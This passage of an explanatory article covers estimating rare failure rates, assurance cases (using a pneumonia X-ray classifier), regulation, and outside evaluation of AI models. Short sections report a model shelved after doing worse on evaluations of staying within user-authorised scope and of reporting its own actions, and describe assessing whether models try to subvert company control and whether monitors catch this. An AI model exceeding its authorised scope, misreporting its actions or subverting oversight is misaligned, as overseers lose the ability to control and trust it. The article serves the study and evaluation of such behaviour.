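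The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round, so the program doesn't have to find a very rare event in one step. If a tenth survive each round and it takes seven rounds to reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or 1 in 10 million.

The method rarely gave an estimate of zero. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered than those of an earlier activation-based method by Wu and Hilton, which tended to be too high. Parulekar and Liu show that their method generally did better when an underestimate and an overestimate by the same factor were treated as about equally bad, and that the older method did better when underestimates were treated as much worse.

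All these results come from models with one to four layers and inputs made of unrelated tokens. The fitted distribution also allows combinations of activations that no text could produce, and it can miss unusual combinations found in real texts. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits on harmful behaviour.

### Knowing what users will send

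Every estimate described here depends on a distribution of inputs that the tester takes as given. Uesato and colleagues knew how often each track or pose occurred because a program generated them, but nobody has such a program for real roads. If the simulator produces too little fog, the weighted results will carry the same error. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts will follow the same distribution as the tested ones. They note that people who want harmful answers may change their prompts in response to the model, but they did not test how accurate the forecasts are under distribution shift.

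Methods that study answers to a fixed prompt don't measure how failure rates vary between prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording can change a request's failure probability by several powers of ten. Suppose one wording fails once in a million answers and another once in a thousand. If 1% of users choose the riskier wording, the overall rate is about 1 in 90,000. If 10% do, it is about 1 in 10,000. Estimating the overall rate therefore requires knowing how often users choose each wording, however precisely the two probabilities are measured.

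Partial knowledge of the inputs can still be useful. The hospital with the pneumonia classifier can count how many X-rays come from each scanner, even though it can't assign a probability to every possible X-ray. If it has measured the classifier's error rate on each scanner, it can update the overall rate when usage changes, without new tests. For example, suppose the classifier still misreads every image from the portable scanner and errs on 5% of the others. If the portable scanner's share of X-rays rose from 0.1% to 5%, the overall error rate would rise from about 5% to nearly 10%. This calculation assumes that the error rate on each scanner stays the same, which may not hold if staff start using the portable machine for different patients. It also can't account for scanners the hospital may buy later.

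## What can each kind of test contribute to an assurance case?

The hospital knows roughly how often the pneumonia classifier errs on its patients. It also knows that the developer has repaired the fault with the portable scanner, and that several searches found no others. It still has to work out what would happen to a patient whose pneumonia the classifier missed, and whether anyone would notice if the classifier got worse. An assurance case combines the test results with such facts.

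### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts from a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The writers break this claim into smaller ones, each of which needs evidence, and explain why the smaller claims would together be enough to support it. They also list defeaters, the engineering term for doubts about how the evidence could be wrong or the argument could fail.

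Britain made assurance cases a routine part of offshore safety after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators argue in writing that each platform was safe, rather than only follow detailed rules.

A written case can still be poor. The Royal Air Force had a written safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one of them caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Writing down doubts is meant to prevent such mistakes.

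### A case for the X-ray classifier

Suppose the hospital's top claim is that it can safely use the retrained classifier to choose the order in which radiologists read adult chest X-rays, provided a radiologist reads every image within four hours. A short case might look like this.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Type of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses at most 10% of pneumonias | A random sample of the hospital's recent X-rays | Held-out data | The labels may miss the same faint pneumonias |
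| No scanner in the building makes its answers worthless | 50 random images from each type of scanner | Probing | Staff may change a scanner's settings |
| It responds to the lungs, not to tubes or marks | Pairs of images that differ only in the tube or mark | Probing | It may use a cue nobody thought of |
| A missed pneumonia waits at most four hours | A timer in the reading software, and staff rotas | Limits on use | Staff may ignore the timer on busy nights |
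| The hospital will notice if the miss rate rises | A weekly comparison with the radiologists' readings | Monitoring | The classifier's answer may sway the radiologists |
| The version in use is the version tested | Records of every software update | Neither kind of test | The supplier may update it without notice |

Supporting the first claim takes a large sample, because only patients with pneumonia count towards it. If one patient in 20 has the disease, a random sample of 4,000 will contain about 200 cases. If the classifier misses 10 of them, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 9%.

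The scanner test combines both methods, because the tester chooses the scanners on purpose but draws each scanner's images at random.

The four-hour rule affects how good the classifier has to be. If a hospital sees 5,000 pneumonia cases a year and the classifier misses 5% of them at first reading, 250 patients will wait longer than they should. If the hospital dropped the rule and let the classifier send people home, the same miss rate would mean 250 missed diagnoses.

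The rule also makes monitoring possible, because a radiologist's reading gives every image a label. With about 96 pneumonias a week, a miss rate of 5% means about five misses. An alarm set at ten misses a week would sound by chance about once a year. If the miss rate rose to 15%, the alarm would sound within the first week more than nine times in ten. Monitoring can catch changes after installation, but it finds faults only after they have affected patients, and a weekly total could still hide a high miss rate on a rare scanner.

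### Failure rates too low to test

A delay of a few hours is a fairly mild failure, so the hospital may accept it for a few percent of pneumonia patients. Aircraft engineers aim for about one failure in a billion flight hours when a failure could destroy an airliner. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can demonstrate such a rate for software by testing. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

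Butler and Finelli also considered the remedy of running several independently written programs and comparing their outputs. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But engineers would have to show that the failures were independent, and that takes about as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Data-driven models have the same problem. The image classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10.

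Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a record without failures should lead someone to expect. If a tester starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of failing in the next hour is about 1 in 1,000, which is a million times higher than 1 in a billion.

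Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, did the calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a company would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. The company would also update its software many times along the way, and it isn't clear how many of the earlier miles would still count.

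Large fleets can accumulate mileage faster, but the results may still be uncertain. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 34% chance of causing no deaths over 100 million miles. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so the same mileage provides far better evidence about them.

### Replies to the testing limit

Some engineers reply that most systems don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. A rarely used emergency shutdown system might need to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A tester can show that with 99% confidence by running about 4,600 random demands without a failure. The demands have to be drawn from an operational profile, which lists the situations the system will face and how often each occurs. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T, promoted such profiles in the early 1990s. Drawing tests from a profile serves the same purpose as sampling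 from the deployment distribution, and the profile also provides the frequencies that importance sampling needs. Using a profile doesn't reduce the number of random tests required, and the estimated failure rate will be wrong if the profile is.

Other engineers add evidence from outside the tests. Suppose the way a car was designed makes an assessor 90% confident that its death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The assessor has no view on how the remaining 10% of belief is spread over higher rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues set out in 2011, uses whichever spread is least favourable to the claim being made. Here the claim is that the car is no more dangerous than a human driver, whose death rate per mile is b. The least favourable spread puts the 90% exactly at b/10 and the 10% just above b. After n miles without a death, the odds that the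 claim is false are then about

(0.1 / 0.9) · exp(−0.9 · b · n)

These odds fall to 1 in 19, which means 95% confidence, after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million.

The saving depends entirely on the initial confidence. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 300 million miles, more than the plain calculation requires. For ordinary aircraft software, confidence comes from requirements that engineers trace to the code, from reviews and from tests that exercise every decision in the program. These methods provide little evidence about a neural network, whose behaviour is determined mostly by its parameters, and there is no agreed way to justify 90% confidence from the quality of its training data.

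A simpler safeguard can supply some of the missing confidence. Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how to combine a complicated system with a second one simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Suppose a learned controller fails on one demand in 1,000, and engineers put the probability that a formally checked shut-off contains any fault at 1 in 100. The probability that both fail on a given demand is at most

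0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Random testing can establish the first figure, but the second is a judgement about a proof and its assumptions. The method also works only if engineers can specify when the shut-off should act. This is much easier for a vehicle about to hit a wall than for a chatbot about to give bad advice.

### What the rules require

Few rules require proof of a particular failure rate for a data-driven model. The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" uses, such as many medical devices, and the most capable general-purpose models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a binding regulation for software that ranks medical images by urgency. Carmakers use ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but its abilities are inadequate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management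 Framework.

| Rule | Wording | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | Mainly held-out data |
| AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk systems) | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Held-out data for accuracy, probing for the rest |
| AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" | Probing |
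| FDA regulation on image triage software | "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts" | Held-out data, with enough cases from each subgroup |
| ISO 21448 | "absence of unreasonable risk" | Probing of known dangerous scenarios, and driving in varied conditions to find unknown ones |
| NIST framework | Performance "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" | Held-out data from the setting of use |

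The FDA regulation comes closest to addressing the pneumonia classifier's original problem, because it includes differences in image acquisition among the features that can define a subgroup. A developer who treated each type of scanner as a subgroup would have had to find enough portable images to estimate the error rate on them. But the developer still has to decide which subgroups are important, and might leave out a scanner that supplies 0.1% of images.

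Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against adversarial examples where appropriate and to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. It sets no minimum thresholds, so developers choose their own and must justify them. Two classifiers with very different miss rates could therefore both comply.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. As passed in 2024, the Act applied its high-risk requirements from August 2026, or from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a manufacturer needs to check the current text for its own product.

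### Deciding whether to release a language model

AI companies also use both kinds of evidence when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI says it gives outside teams early versions of its models to supplement its internal evaluations. These teams run benchmarks and open-ended tests using their own methods. Before GPT-5 was released, they examined deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking, among other things.

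Developers don't always present such results as failure rates in ordinary use. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that its long simulated scenarios concern difficult or high-stakes situations. Anthropic added that no single research team could explore all the useful scenarios, which is a good reason for several teams to test models.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope that users had authorised and the other on reporting its own actions. OpenAI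 confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

Deciding not to release a model takes less evidence than deciding to release it. If a new model does clearly worse than an older one on the same tests under the same conditions, the company has a reason to hold it back, even if nobody knows how often either would misbehave in use. If the new model does equally well, the company can conclude only that it is probably no worse in the respects tested, and both models could still be unacceptable.

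### Who tests, and what they can publish

A developer that tests its own model has a reason to stop looking for weaknesses once the results are good enough. Outside testers help only if they have enough access to find weaknesses, are no worse off for reporting them, and can publish what they find.

The right to publish affects the evidence in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose an outside team has an 80% chance of finding the fault in a bad model, so that 20% of bad models get a clean report. If the company can hire three such teams and suppress any report it dislikes, the chance that a bad model gets at least one clean report rises to

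1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

A reader who saw only the clean report would have no way to know about the other two.

Of the recent arrangements described here, Anthropic's gives outside testers the broadest access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and office space. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) adds that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work and can't veto its reports, but can require METR to remove certain categories of information.

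These removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps, so readers know where they have to rely on METR's judgement.

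Outside review can change a conclusion even when the reviewer agrees with most of it. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

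Financial independence is a harder problem. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's findings may be sound, but readers have more reason to ask what would happen to the contract after a bad report.

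OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, show how an assessor's access can limit its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can see a handful of models and their unedited written reasoning, and at least one of these models is used only inside OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can redact non-public information.

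Transluce can't publish results about models that remain internal, so a public report that finds no problems would provide no direct evidence about those models. Transluce will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

Critics say this isn't the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx values these conversations because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects the relationships to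 deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo Research's project resembles an assurance case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

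| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records, which are evidence about design |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Probing |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring of real use |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Tests of the monitors on known examples |

The third claim depends on the fourth, because months of internal use without a recorded attempt would mean little if the monitors usually missed attempts. Similarly, a search that finds nothing means little without a positive control. None of the four is a conventional score on held-out questions. The third comes closest, since it concerns tasks that employees gave the models, but outside customers may give them different tasks.

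Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### Can safety benchmarks support a release?

Researchers disagree about how far a company can rely on standard safety benchmarks, which are mostly fixed lists of dangerous or manipulative prompts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found three main weaknesses. Of the 210, 170 cover only risks that researchers already understand, using cases fixed in advance. Only two test for risks nobody had foreseen. And 166 mainly report the share of cases a model passes or fails, which counts a rude answer the same as a recipe for a weapon unless the benchmark also grades severity.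 Only 36 benchmarks do, and only 14 of those justify their grades with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

Yu and colleagues also object to calling these shares probabilities of harm, because a benchmark may contain equal numbers of prompts on subjects that users raise at very different rates. They suggest a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

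They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model refused 97.8% of the benchmark's prompts about self-harm, a subject that made up 0.05% of real queries, so the formula gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries. It refused 84.8% of prompts for sexual content, which made up 5.9% of real queries, so the formula gives about 1 in 110. (The paper's table has a figure about seven times lower for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The share of prompts the model didn't refuse was about seven times higher for sexual content than for self-harm on the benchmark, but the estimated rate in real use is about 800 times higher.

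The correction makes the figures more relevant, but it assumes that the model refuses real requests on a subject as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests. People write to chatbots about self-harm in many ways that no benchmark includes. The formula also leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many unwanted sexual answers.

Kaur accepts much of this criticism but still defends safety benchmarks, comparing them to early drug trials. After the thalidomide disaster, regulators kept using trials that were too small to reveal rare injuries, but worked out how large a trial had to be to support a given claim. After auditing eight benchmark collections, Kaur similarly concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to support claims about common harms but several orders of magnitude too small to support claims about rare catastrophic ones.

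Kaur sets two conditions besides size. The test prompts have to represent what users will send, and good behaviour on them has to carry over to different prompts. Yu and colleagues mostly attack benchmarks on these two conditions, while Kaur's defence is strongest on size, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A company could reasonably cite a clean benchmark to support the claim that its model rarely helps with a common, well-defined kind of harmful request, provided it showed that the prompts resemble real ones and that it hadn't trained the model on them. The same benchmark couldn't support a claim that the model will never help anyone build a biological weapon. For that, the company would have to rely on skilled probing, limits on who can use the model, and monitoring.

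Kaur adds that when failures are very rare, a more sensitive judge can help where more prompts can't. If the judge also counts nearly harmful answers, there are enough cases to measure. The test then measures near misses, and a low rate of them supports a claim about real harm only if the two rise and fall together.

### What a test report should state

A reader can't judge either kind of test from its result alone. Each needs somewhat different details.

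| Detail | Held-out test | Targeted probing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | The population, the dates and the sampling method | The suspected weakness and how testers looked for it |
| Amount of testing | The number of independent patients, users or recordings | The number of separate campaigns, the hours and the tries |
| Scoring | How experts made the labels and how often they disagreed | What counted as a failure and how often the judge was wrong |
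| Link to training | How often developers had used the test set | Whether developers had trained on similar cases |
| Result | The error rate with its margin, overall and by subgroup | Each failure found, the repair and the result of a retest |
| Meaning of a clean result | An upper limit on the failure rate | How often the same search finds a known weakness |

Both reports should identify the exact version tested and any filters or monitors that were running, since a chatbot with its filters off may behave quite differently from the product. For a language model, both should also state how often the model appeared to detect that it was being tested.

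Outside testers should disclose who paid them, what access they asked for and didn't get, and what the company removed from the report. Transluce plans to do this using AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says testers also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. A hospital can repeat a test on its own X-rays if the developer describes the method well enough. Few outsiders could repeat METR's work inside Anthropic, so readers of that work depend much more on the disclosures.

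For the retrained pneumonia classifier, the entry "50 images from the portable scanner, no errors" leaves out most of what the hospital needs to know. A more useful entry would state that a radiographer drew the 50 images at random from one scanner's records for March, that none came from patients in the training data, that two radiologists agreed on every label, and that the result is consistent with an error rate of up to 6%. It would also record that nobody has tested the classifier on images from the two scanners the hospital plans to buy next year.
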